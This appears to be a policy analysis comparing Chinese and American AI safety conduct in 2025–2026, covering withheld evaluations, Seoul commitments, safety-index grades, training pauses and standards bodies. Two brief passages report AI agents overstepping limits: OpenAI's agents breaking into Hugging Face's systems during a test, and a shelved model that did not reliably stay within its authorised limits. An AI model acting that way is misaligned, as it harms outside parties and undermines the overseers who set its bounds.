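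Some tests appear in neither count. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but has not published the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the state think tank CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found high risks in some, but withheld the names in most of its results. The published scope of CAICT's regular tests has also narrowed. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) notes that the first round, in April 2024, covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while later updates were much less comprehensive. Officials may know more about these dangers than the public does, so missing results are better evidence of secrecy than of indifference.

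#### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu AI signed at the summit, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers found that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

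American companies at first did better than the Chinese signatories at keeping the promise to publish a framework. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by March 2025, most of them American and none Chinese. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for a safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or removed the most demanding part of theirs, the promises to pause development at specified danger levels.

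Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes it difficult to treat companies' conduct as national conduct. It gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws. Anthropic came first and xAI seventh of nine, so the range within the United States was very wide. The Independent reported that Chinese companies received the lowest grades in an earlier edition. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence and hopes that the grades will put pressure on companies, but it failed companies from all three places, which is evidence against a simple national bias.

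#### Pauses and an accord

American companies also paused some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI then halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

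The companies lost time and revenue during these pauses, which makes the pauses better evidence of concern than any essay by a chief executive. But the pauses also followed real failures that threatened the companies with lawsuits and investigations, and an unworried company might have stopped for those reasons alone. The shelved model is stronger evidence because the problem appeared in internal tests, before the model could harm any customers. A smaller parallel comes from China, where Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to a September report by Concordia AI. A staged release can give a company time to find dangerous uses, but it can also help the company manage demand.

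The American government asked for less. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A researcher who discounts the Chinese companies' pledges because no regulator enforces them should also discount the accord until auditors have reported and a company has changed its plans as a result.

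### Why conduct is ambiguous too

A strict rule may have little to do with the danger a researcher is studying. China's safety standards cover political content, and one that CSET translated also calls for a security assessment of the hardware supply chain. A government could impose both requirements to protect its political control and reduce its dependence on foreign chips, even if it did not believe that AI might escape human control.

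The timing of rules can also mislead. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China tightens control when it feels strong technologically and economically, and relaxes its rules to promote growth when it fears falling behind. New restrictions in 2026 might therefore reflect confidence in Chinese models more than fear of them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by looking at what the new rules cover. A general swing towards control would tighten content rules along with everything else, whereas fear of extreme risks should produce specific requirements on weapons, self-replication or shutdown.

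Inaction is just as hard to interpret, because a government may want to reduce a risk but lack the people to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation between Washington and Beijing can fail even when leaders support it, because cooperation needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. In the United States, the leadership of those agencies also changes with each administration. China's standards committee recently built up some capacity by setting up a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs include a representative of a police research institute, so the group may well give cybercrime and public order as much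 attention as loss of control.

Measures that take little effort can help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of will. Building a laboratory to test for biological risks takes years and scarce specialists, but publishing the results of a test a company has already run takes little work. Weak capacity might explain why Chinese firms run fewer tests than American ones, but it can't explain why DeepSeek keeps its results private or why CAICT leaves out company names. Commercial secrecy or fear of bad publicity seems more likely.

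### The argument over whether China is serious

Writers who disagree about China's seriousness often rely on different evidence.

| View | Evidence it relies on | Evidence that fits it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Concern is real and rising (Sheehan, 2024) | Warnings by influential scientists, safety research, the Party's 2024 plenum decision | Little safety research by leading companies |
| Experts are serious, but action lags (AI Frontiers, 2025) | CnAISDA's lack of staff and budget, unfulfilled Seoul commitments | Shanghai AI Lab's tests for catastrophic risks |
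| The Party's aims shape what "safety" means (China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025)) | Censorship in safety standards, political limits on companies and scientists | Official documents on weapons and loss of control |
| American warnings are "fear marketing" (Chinese media reports cited by NDTV) | American firms' commercial motives, confidence in Party control | The standards committee's warning about self-improving AI |

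Sheehan and AI Frontiers both acknowledge evidence against their own views. Sheehan notes that Chinese companies published little safety research, and AI Frontiers calls Shanghai AI Lab's work a significant step forward. Their views also differ less than their emphasis suggests. Sheehan argued that concern was spreading from scientists to policymakers, but wrote that it was unclear what the government would do about it. A year later, AI Frontiers found that the government had done little. The same three people wrote the AI Frontiers article and the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, so the two should count as one assessment.

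The sceptics at China Media Project accept that scientists on both sides should talk about catastrophic risks, but argue that the Party's goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do. This is a strong argument against treating a Chinese safety rule as proof of shared concern, but a weaker one for concluding that the concern is absent, because a government can censor chatbots and also worry about biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, which censorship alone does not explain well.

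The evidence from 2026 supports Sheehan's view of the direction of change and AI Frontiers' view of how far it has gone. Official documents have become more specific, safety research has grown and a respected safety advocate leads the new standards group. But companies still have no legal duty to test for the most dangerous forms of misuse, and half of the ten leading firms reported no safety results in the year to May. The Chinese government seems to take extreme risks seriously enough to plan for them, but it has not yet imposed large costs on its companies to reduce them.

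Most of that description also fits the American federal government, which in 2026 had a testing institute, a voluntary accord and no law requiring tests for extreme risks. The main differences are in US state laws and the conduct of a few companies. In either country, a national law would be much stronger evidence of seriousness than another speech or pledge if it required developers to test whether their models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control, and allowed a regulator to block a model that failed.
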